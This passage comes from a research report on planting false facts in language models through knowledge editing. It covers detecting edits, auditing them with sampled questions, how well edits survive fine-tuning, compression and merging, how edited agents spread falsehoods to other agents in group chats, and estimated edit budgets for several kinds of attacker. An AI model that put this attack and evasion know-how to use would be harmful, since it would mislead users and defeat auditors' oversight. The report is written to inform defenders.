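| ROME, CounterFact | 90 of 100 | 8.7% | 87,000 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 90 of 100 | 13% | 126,000 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 77 of 100 | 20% | 204,000 |

About one flagged fact in 145 would be a real edit in the best case, and about one in 2,700 in the worst. The classifier would still reduce the auditor's list from a million facts to 14,000, but someone would have to check those by other means. It would be more useful for checking a single suspicious answer. If a user had already noticed that a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a positive result would help to show that the error came from an edit rather than from the training data.

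### Telling kinds of edit apart

A developer may have made many honest edits to keep a model up to date, so a defender would also want to know which edits are harmful. Li and colleagues built classifiers that sort answers into six groups: unedited answers, factual updates, and four kinds of harmful edits, which plant misinformation, bias, insults or bad advice.

Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on 70 per cent of a 1,432-question dataset, or about 1,000 examples. For open-weight models, the classifiers used the hidden state at the end of the question. For closed models, which the researchers simulated by ignoring the internals of open ones, the classifiers used the question, the model's reply and the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. They tested four models, including Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and three editing methods: FT-M, which fine-tunes part of one layer; GRACE, which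 uses an external memory; and UnKE, which is designed for free text. They did not test ROME or MEMIT.

F1 averaged 0.745, where 1 is perfect, and even the best result had an error rate of 13.8 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques are not yet good enough to deal with malicious edits.

Unedited answers were the hardest group to recognize. The best classifier for closed models labelled an average of 31 of the roughly 83 unedited answers in the test set as edited (about 37 per cent), but it missed only about 4 per cent of the edited answers. A simpler version that used the text but not the probabilities missed about 10 per cent of the edited answers and wrongly flagged 24 unedited ones. Adding the probabilities evidently made the classifier more likely to label any answer as edited.

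Only 2 per cent of UnKE's edits to Llama2-13B-chat worked, yet the best classifier for that model still achieved an F1 of 0.82, which casts doubt on what these classifiers detect. Li and colleagues infer that even a failed edit leaves recognizable traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers partly recognized the type of question. Questions in the insult group read differently from ones about the career of a nineteenth-century politician, and many of the unedited questions came from a different source than the edited ones. The check on the unedited model showed that the classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* didn't have this advantage.

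Such a system might well also put a planted fact in the wrong group. Many of its examples of misinformation express objectionable opinions, such as that it is fine to cheat on taxes, while its factual updates are plain statements about people and things. A planted statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" looks much more like a factual update, and a classifier could identify it as misinformation only if it had correct information about the tower's location.

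### Edits made with an unfamiliar method

All these classifiers learn from examples of edits, but an auditor usually won't know which method the attacker used. *Has this Fact been Edited?* assumes the method is known. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL and report that it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. It also detected in-context edits made with IKE from the output probabilities alone. But they found that such classifiers need separate training for each method and do not transfer well to methods they weren't trained on.

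Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained classifiers on edits made with one method and tested them on edits made with another. In 111 of 144 comparisons of precision, recall and F1, the classifiers kept more than 60 per cent of their score on the original method.

The two findings differ less than they seem to. A classifier that keeps 60 per cent of an F1 of 0.8 scores 0.48, too low to rely on. If the classifiers partly recognized the type of question, that ability would transfer to any editing method, because the questions stayed the same. An auditor could train a separate classifier for each published method and run them all, but each one would add false alarms, and an attacker might use an unpublished method.

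### How many questions would find a planted fact?

An auditor without a classifier can ask the model about known facts and check the answers against a reliable source. Suppose there are M facts that the auditor could check and N of them are now false. A question chosen at random misses all the false facts with probability 1 − N/M. If the auditor asks n such questions, the chance of hitting at least one false fact is about

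1 − (1 − N/M)ⁿ

Nobody knows how many checkable facts a model contains, but a million is a convenient figure for illustration. The chances are then:

| False facts (N) | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of hitting at least one false fact depends almost entirely on nN/M, the number the auditor should expect to hit. When this number is 1, the chance is 63 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance it has to be about 3, which takes some 30,000 questions for an attack of 100 edits but only 3,000 for an attack of 1,000. Random questions are therefore almost certain to test at least one of a thousand edits but very unlikely to test a single planted falsehood.

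These figures assume that the model gives the planted answer whenever someone asks about an edited fact. In the realistic tests described earlier, Llama-3-8b did so for only about half of the reworded questions. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one of 100 planted facts with 10,000 questions would fall from 63 to about 39 per cent. Asking each question in several wordings would recover some of the difference but take more of the auditor's time.

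An edit with side effects is much easier to find by chance than a precise one. If a single edit also spoiled 20 neighbouring facts, there would be 21 false facts to find instead of one, and an auditor who asked 10,000 questions would find at least one of them about 19 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a ROME edit therefore depends on whether ROME's locality is nearer 42 per cent or nearer that of an unedited model.

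### Wrong answers in a model that makes mistakes anyway

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model has been edited, because unedited models also give wrong answers. In Mao and colleagues' test, the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct answered 33 per cent of the NaturalQuestions correctly. An auditor who asked it 10,000 questions of that difficulty would get about 6,700 wrong answers. If the model contained 100 planted facts among a million, only about one of those wrong answers would come from an edit, and its wording would not distinguish it from the rest.

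Easier questions would reduce the number of mistakes not caused by edits, but a model that answered 95 per cent of them correctly would still make 500 such mistakes in 10,000 questions. A wrong answer is stronger evidence of an edit if the fact is so well known, like the location of the Eiffel Tower, that a model of that size would hardly ever get it wrong.

The auditor learns much more by also putting the same questions to the original model. Mistakes that both models make probably come from the original training, so the auditor can ignore them and look only at answers that differ. Both models should always choose the most probable next token, because random sampling would also produce differences. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, even one different answer needs an explanation, although a hash check would be quicker.

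The comparison is more valuable for a model that its publisher has openly fine-tuned. Suppose the fine-tuning changed 5 per cent of the model's factual answers. After 10,000 questions, the auditor would have about 500 differences to examine instead of 6,700 wrong answers. The most suspicious would be those where the original model was confident and correct and the new one is equally confident but wrong. Fine-tuning can also cause such errors, so they don't prove an attack, but they show where to look more closely.

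An outsider can't compare a closed model's answers with those of an earlier version unless they have access to that version. The company can, by saving each version's answers to a long list of questions and reviewing every factual answer that changes in the next release. This would help against an insider who edits the model shortly before release, as long as the insider can't also alter the saved answers.

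### Testing high-stakes facts first

Testing a model on randomly sampled facts is as likely to check the height of an obscure hill as the maximum dose of a common drug. An attacker is unlikely to choose targets at random, because they presumably want to change what people believe about a medicine, a company, a politician or a war.

An auditor can improve the odds of finding an edit by testing important facts instead of random ones. If the attacker has planted a single fact, 10,000 random questions would have a 1 per cent chance of hitting it, while a list of 10,000 important facts might have a 30 per cent chance of including it. The best list depends on how people use the model. For a hospital it would include doses and drug interactions, and for a school the main facts in the history syllabus. The auditor should keep the exact questions private, because an attacker who knew the list could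 choose a target outside it.

Where an error came from also matters less for high-stakes questions. If a model gives a dangerous drug dose, the hospital has to correct the answer or stop using the model for such questions, whether someone planted the error or the model learned it in training.

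## Do planted facts survive later changes to the model and spread to others?

Fine-tuning an edited model usually weakens the planted facts without removing them all. Between about a quarter and nearly all of the facts survive, depending on the model, the editing method and the training. The evidence on compressing and merging models comes mainly from a related technique that plants about ten harmless phrases. In simulated group chats, unedited models gave an edited model's false answer in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of cases, but only while text from the chat was in their input.

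### Fine-tuning after an edit

People who download a model often fine-tune it without suspecting that it contains edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits survive this. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits in models with up to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models on unrelated questions about everyday reasoning. They used either full fine-tuning or one of two low-rank methods, LoRA and DoRA.

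The table shows efficacy, in per cent, for edits from zsRE. The low-rank column gives the range across LoRA and DoRA.

| Method and model | Edits | Before fine-tuning | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.1 | 84.5–85.3 | 98.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.3 | 81.7–84.7 | 99.0 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 77.9 | 43.5–45.2 | 81.2 |
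| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 93.1 | 54.5–55.1 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B | 100 | 86.0 | 72.0–76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama2-7B | 1,000 | 93.2 | 50.5–51.5 | 24.4 |

On average, full fine-tuning reduced efficacy by 38 per cent and the low-rank methods reduced it by 29 or 30 per cent. But the average for full fine-tuning combines two very different losses, about 5 per cent on GPT-J and 74 per cent on Llama2. Llama2 did badly with both editing methods and every number of edits, so full fine-tuning may simply have changed the model drastically.

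The low scores may also overstate survival. On CounterFact, the fully fine-tuned Llama2 gave the planted answer the higher probability for about 48 per cent of AlphaEdit's edits, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

Large sets of edits lost more efficacy than small ones. After low-rank fine-tuning, GPT-J's efficacy was about 89 per cent with 100 MEMIT edits but 67 per cent with 10,000. Efficacy also depended on the training data. In one comparison on GPT-J, it was 90 per cent after training on the reasoning questions but 76 per cent after training on HotpotQA, a question set covering many more facts.

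These survival rates are approximate because some published figures conflict. In one GPT-J test with 10,000 CounterFact edits, Cheng and colleagues report that low-rank fine-tuning reversed more than 20 per cent of successful edits but lowered efficacy by only 5 points. Edits that began working after the fine-tuning can't explain the difference, because fewer than 1 per cent of the edits had failed before it.

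### What replaces an erased falsehood

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a test closer to a small attack. They used ROME to plant 50 false facts in GPT-2 XL, each in a fresh copy of the model, then fine-tuned every copy. They removed any training text that shared a significant word with the edited facts, so that fine-tuning couldn't directly contradict the edits.

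One edit planted the false fact that Apple, not Microsoft, developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The table shows the model's most probable answers as it trained on ordinary web text. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 epochs | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
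| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

The planted answer faded quickly, but the true one didn't return. This was typical of the 50 edits, and in most cases the model switched to another answer of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern. In one of their examples, the edit changed the model's answer about where a man worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Fine-tuning a maliciously edited model may therefore replace the attacker's falsehood with a random one.

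Wen and Zhang also followed 100 facts that the model had learned in its original training. About 80 per cent survived each of four kinds of fine-tuning, and the edited facts generally did worse. ROME had raised the probability of its edited answers to over 99 per cent, compared with about 60 for the original facts, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that a fact will survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang suggest that ordinary facts last longer because the model learned them from many different texts and stores them across many layers.

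ROME's edits survived best when the training data was other facts in CounterFact's format, and much less well when it was web text, film reviews or instructions. An attacker usually can't know which kind later users will choose.

### Why unrelated training can weaken an edit

Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. They suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite the little-used directions that hold AlphaEdit's edits because this doesn't affect the training examples.

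This explanation is incomplete. In simple gradient training, an example with key k changes the matrix by a multiple of gkᵀ, where g is a column that depends on the model's error. The output for the edited subject's key, k\*, then changes by a multiple of g(kᵀk\*), which is zero if k is at a right angle to k\*. Training on text whose keys are nearly at right angles to k\* therefore does little to overwrite the edit.

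Fine-tuning can still weaken the edit by changing earlier layers, because those layers produce the subject's key. In the toy memory, AlphaEdit's edited matrix is [[0, 1.5], [2, −0.5]], which turns the Eiffel Tower's key, (1, 0), into the vector for Rome, (0, 2). If fine-tuning moved the key to (0.8, 0.6), the matrix would return (0.9, 1.3), part of the way back to Paris. ROME's edited matrix, [[0, 0], [2, 1]], would return (0, 2.2), which still points towards Rome. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the difference, but the example shows how an edit can fail even if the matrix that contains it doesn't change.

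Tests that trained only some layers fit this account. Cheng and colleagues planted 1,000 CounterFact falsehoods in Llama2 with AlphaEdit and then trained only the layers they had not edited. Efficacy fell from 100 to 60 per cent, almost as far as when they trained only the edited layers. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th, which can't affect the subject's key in layer 1. The edited facts survived as well as the original ones.

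Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training selected layers removes more edits than training the whole model. This conclusion is doubtful, because their comparison gives an efficacy of 91 per cent after training every layer, while their main results for the same model, method and number of edits range from 49 to 57 per cent.

### Quantization, pruning and merging

People also change models to make them smaller or to combine their abilities. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it. Pruning sets the weights that seem least important to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models into one.

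The best measurements of how edits survive these changes come from fingerprinting, in which developers plant unusual associations so that they can later recognize copies of their model. For example, a developer might make the model answer "MICROSOFT" to the phrase "MODEL OWNER". Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, planted ten such pairs in each of several models. They compared ordinary AlphaEdit with FPEdit, a version of AlphaEdit adapted for fingerprints. The table gives the share of replies that began with the planted answer, in per cent:

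| Later change | AlphaEdit, Llama-3.2-3B | AlphaEdit, Qwen-3-8B | FPEdit, Llama-3.2-3B | FPEdit, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 56.8 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.0 | 46.2 | 50.4 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 60.2 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 72.6 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 74.6 | 54.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 71.6 | 43.0 | 82.8 | 15.0 |
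| Pruning 30% of weights | 74.2 | 69.4 | 87.4 | 48.8 |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 61.6 | 46.0 | 74.6 | 7.6 |
| Merging, other model weighted 0.2 | – | 30.4 | – | 64.2 |
| Merging, other model weighted 0.4 | – | 24.0 | – | 4.0 |

Quantization to 8 bits did little damage. The harsher changes affected the two models very differently, and FPEdit's fingerprints almost disappeared from Qwen after 40 per cent pruning. With only ten pairs per model, a few unusually fragile ones can greatly affect the result. AlphaEdit's score on Qwen rose after 30 per cent pruning, which probably doesn't mean that pruning generally strengthens edits.

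*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better survival, with 94 to 100 per cent of its fingerprints remaining after fine-tuning. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model gave FPEdit's planted answers only 33 to 73 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. The two groups used mostly different models, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose the highest learning rates at which training remained stable. Neither group was a neutral judge, because Wang, Liu and colleagues developed FPEdit and Li and colleagues were comparing it with their own method.

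The MCEdit method lasted longer partly because it accepts any of several answers to each phrase. After 4-bit quantization, one planted answer vanished while another to the same phrase became more common. This redundancy is useful to a developer who wants to identify a model, but less so to an attacker who needs the model to say "Rome" rather than just any wrong city.

### How far a fingerprint resembles a false fact

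A fingerprint is easier to preserve than a typical false fact. Its designers choose a phrase for which the model has no strong answer, while an edit about the Eiffel Tower has to override the answer "Paris". A fingerprint also only has to work for one exact phrase. Wang and colleagues compute its key from that phrase alone, without the random preceding text that helps ROME's edits work in different contexts. They don't want rewordings to trigger the answer, because that would cause false matches.

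Li and colleagues found that, with AlphaEdit, adding the planted phrase to the end of an unrelated sentence triggered its answer 67 per cent of the time when the phrase was in capitals, but only 6 per cent of the time when it was in lower case. A planted fact that depended so heavily on capital letters would be nearly useless to an attacker.

The fingerprint results therefore show that compression doesn't reliably remove an edit, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary falsehoods survive. Neither can results from backdoors. Youssef and colleagues cite a method that plants backdoors by editing and report that these persist through fine-tuning, but a backdoor also relies on a special trigger that ordinary training text may never contain.

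### When other text contradicts the planted fact

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might therefore receive a passage that places it in Paris. The user's message might also contain the correct answer.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, tested the opposite conflict. They gave unedited models false text and asked about 1,000 facts from CounterFact. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in per cent:

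| Text supplied with the question | Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| False answer without evidence | 47.7 | 75.7 | 96.0 |
| False answer with evidence written by the agent | 87.1 | 90.6 | 96.7 |
| False answer with evidence written by GPT-4 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 99.9 |

These models usually answered from the text in their input rather than from what they had learned in training, especially when the text included invented evidence. If input text overrides edited facts as easily, an accurate document would often correct a planted falsehood. But edited facts may be harder to override, because an edit can make a model assign a much higher probability to the planted answer than it does to ordinary facts.

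The group chats in the same study are a less direct test. Ju and colleagues edited one model with ROME and compared its answers alone with its answers in a chat with four unedited models. On CounterFact, Vicuna gave the planted answer 98.6 per cent of the time alone but 54.4 per cent in the chat. Gemma's rate fell from 93.4 to 58.1 per cent, while LLaMA 3's hardly changed, from 80.6 to 81.6 per cent. On zsRE, all three rates fell by 19 to 52 percentage points.

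Some of the edited models evidently switched to the other models' answers, but the chat also made the input much longer, which alone could have weakened the edit. A cleaner experiment would add one accurate passage to the question and change nothing else. Until the effect is clearer, a defender can't assume that retrieval will correct a planted fact, and retrieval can't help if the documents don't cover the subject.

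### How a false claim spreads between models

Ju and colleagues designed the group chats to test whether one edited model could mislead others. They imagined a platform where outside developers contribute agents, meaning language models that have assigned roles and talk to one another. The attacker can change one agent's weights but not its instructions, because the platform gives every agent the same harmless ones.

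The attack has two stages. The first makes the agent more persuasive. The researchers had the model answer questions both briefly and at length with supporting evidence, which didn't have to be true. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, to make it prefer the long version. In the second stage, they used a single ROME edit to plant a falsehood, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football.

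In the standard test, the edited agent and four unedited ones, all based on the same model, discussed the edited fact for three rounds. Every agent could read all the messages, and the edited agent spoke first. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 falsehoods from each dataset. The table gives the share of the unedited agents' answers that matched the falsehood, in per cent:

| Model | CounterFact: edit only | CounterFact: persuasion and edit | zsRE: edit only | zsRE: persuasion and edit |
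|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 23.1 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 36.0 | 38.4 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.3 | 50.9 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Persuasion training made a large difference only for Vicuna. For LLaMA 3 and Gemma, it added 2 to 4 points, so most of the spread happened without it. These two models may already have written persuasively enough.

When the researchers reworded the CounterFact questions, the unedited agents gave the false answer only 27 to 32 per cent of the time, even after the full attack. Some had apparently learned the false answer to a particular question without applying it to other wordings.

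Speaking order often mattered more than the persuasion training. With a random order, LLaMA 3's adoption rate on CounterFact rose from 38 to 57 per cent. When the edited agent always spoke last, Gemma's rate fell from 51 to 22 per cent. The false claim also spread further as the conversation went on. In tests with Vicuna, the adoption rate was 46 per cent with one unedited agent and 29 per cent with nine, so a larger group gave some protection.

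Ju and colleagues also planted offensive falsehoods, such as that Lofton is a beggar. After the full attack, the unedited agents repeated these in 10 to 18 per cent of cases. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the models' safety training. But the edited agents gave the offensive answers only 15 to 37 per cent of the time in the chats, so the unedited agents probably encountered them less often.

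The attack left the models' MMLU scores almost unchanged, which Ju and colleagues take as evidence that it is hard to notice. Gemma's result is weak evidence for this, because the model scored only 14 per cent before the attack. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25 per cent, so something was probably wrong with how Gemma was tested.

### Stored conversations

The false claim affected the unedited agents only as text in their input, so it would have no effect on an agent that left the chat and kept no record of the claim, though a stored chat history can reintroduce it.

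To test this, Ju and colleagues split each conversation into 15 pieces, one for each agent's message in each round, and put them into a retrieval system. They then asked unedited models about the same facts without the original chat. For each question, the system retrieved up to ten pieces that seemed relevant.

With ten pieces, the models gave the false CounterFact answer 40 to 51 per cent of the time, about as often as in the chats themselves. For zsRE, the range was 26 to 32 per cent. The stored claims still influenced the models after the edited agent was gone, so an operator would have to find and delete the conversations as well as remove the agent.

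False claims could easily persist in this test because only one stored conversation covered each fact, and the collection contained no encyclopedia or other reliable source. Ju and colleagues suggest adding "guardian" agents that check claims against trusted sources, but they didn't test whether this would stop the spread.

All the models in these chats had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the agents in a chat used the same model. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger model would accept a claim from a smaller one, or whether agents based on different models would correct one another more often. Its adoption rates are evidence that planted facts can spread between agents, but they shouldn't be used to forecast how often this would happen in current commercial systems.

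### Effects on people

Ju and colleagues counted the answers of other models, and the fine-tuning and fingerprint studies counted the answers of the edited model. None of the experiments measured how many people would believe a planted fact, remember it or act on it.

Adoption rates for models are a poor substitute for data on people. Gemma accepted 96 per cent of the false answers it was given without evidence, including claims that contradicted what it had learned. A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would probably reject the claim that it is in Rome, but might accept a false date or drug dose they had no reason to doubt. To measure the effect on people, researchers could give one group an edited model and a similar group the unedited model, let both ask about the same subjects, and test their beliefs some days later.

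## How many edits would a realistic attacker make?

A realistic attacker would probably make between one and about 200 edits, and planting one false claim usually takes fewer than ten. Computing time hardly affects the number, because each extra edit takes only seconds. The number depends more on the attacker's aim, the damage that accumulates in the model, and the chance that someone notices. These figures are this report's estimates, because no known study has counted real attackers' edits or worked out how many they should make.

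### What the edits cost

*EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) timed ten edits to LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They took 6.4 seconds with MEND, 169 with MEMIT and 188 with ROME. MEMIT took about as long in later tests on similar models, at 150 seconds in *Learning to Edit* (2024) and 183 in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026). *EtCon* (2025) reports faster editing on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, at 7.8 seconds per edit with MEMIT and 7.4 with AlphaEdit. At 7.8 seconds each, inserting 100 falsehoods would take about 13 minutes.

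These timings leave out the preparation. According to *Editing Large Language Models*, training MEND's second network took over 7 hours, and collecting the text statistics for ROME and MEMIT can take hours to days. An attacker has to do this only once per model. MEND is about 16 seconds faster per edit than MEMIT, so if MEMIT's statistics already exist, MEND takes less time overall only after about 1,500 edits. MEND's training also needed more than 60 GB of graphics memory. Wang and colleagues measured 31 GB for ROME and 33 GB for MEMIT, which a single data-centre graphics processor can provide.

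Planting a backdoor also takes little data and time. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted knowledge editing for this purpose. With 15 examples, the attack succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time when the models answered without worked examples in the prompt. Youssef and colleagues cite a time of 120 seconds for this attack, which is the figure for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack took 380 seconds on GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

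Getting the edited weights to people who will use them takes far more effort than making the edits. PoisonGPT needed one edit but reached only a few dozen people, and the criminals behind the Privacy Filter copy apparently used hundreds of fake accounts to make it look popular. An intruder has to break into a repository or a server, and an insider risks their job. Nobody seems to have published what this work costs, but it must usually be more than the price of 13 minutes on one processor.

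Once an attacker has access, each further edit takes little extra computation. Writing the falsehoods need not take long either, since Chen and colleagues had language models generate the ones in their test set and then had people check them. If attackers make only a few edits, limited computing power is unlikely to be the reason.

### How many edits one falsehood needs

To place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an attacker starts with one edit that changes the city. Some users will call the tower by another name, some will ask the question in reverse, and some will ask about facts that follow from the location. A rough count of the edits needed is

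1 + a(1 − p) + r + m

where a is the number of other names that users are likely to use, p is the share of those names to which the main edit carries over, r is the number of reversed statements, and m is the number of implied facts that the model stores separately.

For common falsehoods in Llama3-8b, Chen and colleagues' portability score suggests that p is about 0.72. Suppose the tower has three other common names. There might also be two reversed statements, one about the best-known landmark in Paris and one about the landmarks of Rome, and four implied facts (the country, the river, the district and the metro station). The total is then 1 + 3 × (1 − 0.72) + 2 + 4, or about eight edits.

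A specialist claim is harder to carry over to other names (p is about 0.29), but fewer people will check its implications. With three other names, one reversed statement and no implied facts that anyone asks about, the attacker needs about four edits. A false opening date for a small museum might need only one. These inputs are invented, except for the portability scores, and an attacker would choose them based on what the intended audience is likely to ask.

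An attacker can't rely on an edited model to infer what the planted facts imply. In multi-step tests by Mao and colleagues, Llama3-8B recalled every fact planted with ROME but seldom reached the conclusion that followed from them. An attacker who wants users to reach a particular conclusion would do better to plant the conclusion itself.

However, supporting edits can weaken one another, so planting eight related edits doesn't guarantee eight consistent answers. Edits to the tower's city and country can share a key, and a matrix can return only one value for a given key. If the program works out the two corrections separately and then solves for both in one batch, the result is about midway between them, and each takes effect at roughly half strength. If it makes the edits in sequence, the second can partly overwrite the first.

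Some failures may be impossible to fix with more edits. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial" edits, where the original answer returns in certain contexts, such as when the prompt includes a question about the original fact. An edited model that normally says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might answer Paris if the user first asks whether it is in Paris. The researchers found such cases with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. They kept only examples in which the original answer had returned, so their test sets can't show how often this happens.

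A backdoor needs several edits for a different reason. A subject's key stays much the same from one sentence to another, but a trigger's varies with the surrounding text. Li and colleagues therefore computed a separate key and value for each of their 15 examples. Ten were enough for classifying film reviews, while fact-checking needed about five more. The 15 examples together produce one hidden behaviour, so they don't show that an attacker could plant 15 falsehoods in the same time.

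### One claim, a slanted topic or general sabotage

An attacker who wants to change opinions on a whole topic has to plant more than one claim. Han and colleagues imagine a pharmaceutical company that manipulates a model to promote its own drug. A doctor might ask the model which drug to prescribe, and also about side effects, alternatives and official guidelines. Slanting the answers to a dozen such questions, at four to eight edits each, would take roughly 50 to 100 edits.

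Spreading prejudice may take fewer edits, since one biased sentence can affect answers on unrelated topics, but an attacker would have little control over which answers changed.

General sabotage could take one edit or thousands, depending on whether the attacker minds being noticed. With ROME's original code, some single edits could make GPT-J collapse. Making a model quietly unreliable would take far more edits. If people asked about a million facts equally often, making 1 per cent of the answers wrong would take 10,000 edits, unless side effects spoiled other answers as well. A saboteur who can already change the weights has simpler ways to damage the model, so it's hard to see why they would plant thousands of falsehoods.

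### The attack sizes that researchers assume

Published experiments use between one and 10,000 edits, but the larger numbers mostly come from tests of how well a method scales. For example, *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) reports a test with 10,000 simultaneous edits that correct a model's mistakes. The table separates assumptions about attackers from these scaling tests.

| Study | Edits | Reason for the design | What the number represents |
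|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin (PoisonGPT) | 1 | To demonstrate an attack through a model-hosting site | Attack assumption |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | To cause harm at minimum cost without attracting notice | Attack assumption |
| *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* | 1 in the main tests | One malicious edit can already bias a model | Attack assumption |
| Han and colleagues | Probably 1 at a time, for 1,025 facts | To make the attack efficient and hard to detect | Attack assumption of 1; the 1,025 is the size of the test set |
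| Mao and colleagues, stealth test | 5 in sequence | No reason given for the number | Experimental setting; their threat model sets no number |
| Li and colleagues (BadEdit) | 15 examples for one backdoor | The attacker has little data | Attack assumption, supported by tests with fewer examples |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 to 100 in a batch, up to 1,000 in total | To test whether an outsider can recover the edited subjects | Stress test |
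| Mao and colleagues, scale test | 1 to 3,000 in the input | To measure the effect of scale | Stress test |
| Fang and colleagues (AlphaEdit) | 2,000 to 3,000 | To test editing over long sequences | Stress test |
| *Stealth edits to large language models* | 10,000 at once | To test how far the method scales | Stress test |
| Meng and colleagues (MEMIT) | 10,000 in a batch | To update many facts at once | Stress test |

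None of these papers estimates how many edits an attacker would make given their access, aims and risk of discovery. Youssef and colleagues, who make the broadest case that editing is dangerous, mention an attacker who writes "just a few pairs of target facts" but don't say how many would be enough.

Chen and colleagues' reason explains why an attacker would prefer to make few edits, but it doesn't show that one would be enough. The reason given in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* has a similar gap, because it relies on experiments in which one edit made a model more biased or more willing to give unethical answers. A single false claim about a building or a medicine affects other answers much less. Assuming one edit is reasonable for a narrow claim, but it probably underestimates how many edits an attacker would make to target a whole topic.

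### Why a longer list can achieve less

Each extra falsehood gives users another chance to notice that something is wrong. Suppose one false answer in 10,000 leads someone to investigate the model. On average, the model will give 10,000 false answers before an investigation begins, however many edits produce them. A single false claim would therefore reach users about 10,000 times, while 100 equally popular claims would reach them only about 100 times each.

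The real rate of investigation is unknown and would vary by claim. It may be very low because, as Youssef and colleagues point out, users tend to blame false answers on a model's ordinary mistakes. Even so, by this calculation, an attacker with one important claim has a reason not to add unrelated ones. Supporting edits are different because they can remove contradictions that might make a user suspicious.

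Making more edits also makes each one less reliable. In *Learning to Edit*, MEMIT's success score on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 44.8 with one edit to 41.2 with 10, 36.2 with 100 and 29.3 with 1,000. A thousand edits would still plant far more falsehoods, but the attacker's most important one would be less likely to work.

### Estimated edit budgets for five attackers

The table gives this report's estimates of the attack sizes defenders should test against. The estimates cover planted claims and slanted topics, but not general sabotage.

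| Attacker | Estimated edits | Limit that binds | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republisher of an open-weight model | 1–200 | Loss of quality that puts users off | Free-form tests with several hundred planted facts; detection tests on models that are both fine-tuned and edited |
| Intruder into a repository or conversion service | 1–50 | Discovery by the model's many users or its owner | Records of how long altered files stay in use |
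| Insider | 1–20 | Comparison of answers before release | Trials in which reviewers look for planted edits; editing experiments on much larger models |
| Intruder on the serving machine | 1–10 | Time until the company checks or reloads the weights | Records of how long altered copies keep running |
| Someone who can alter only the input | 1–10 per message | Length and visibility of the added text | Tests of how many false facts fit in a short, inconspicuous prompt |

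The republisher can make the most edits because users expect a fine-tuned copy to differ from its base model. The upper limit of 200 is twice the estimate for one slanted topic. Beyond that, damage becomes a serious problem, since AlphaEdit lost many earlier edits within 500 edits in the free-text test described above. Random questions also become more likely to hit a false fact as the number of edits grows. To test an audit, a defender could plant 1, 10, 100 and 200 harmless falsehoods in separate fine-tuned copies and see which ones the auditors find.

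An intruder who replaces the files of a well-known model gains little protection from making only a few edits if someone compares the weights with the original, because the comparison reveals even one edit. The rank of the difference also helps show how many subjects the intruder changed. Otherwise, the intruder's main risk is that the model's many users will notice the edits, and 50 edits are enough for several claims with supporting facts. The most useful test is to change one fact in a copy and check that every user's software rejects the file. The owner should also make sure that reports of strange answers reach someone who can compare the file in use with the original.

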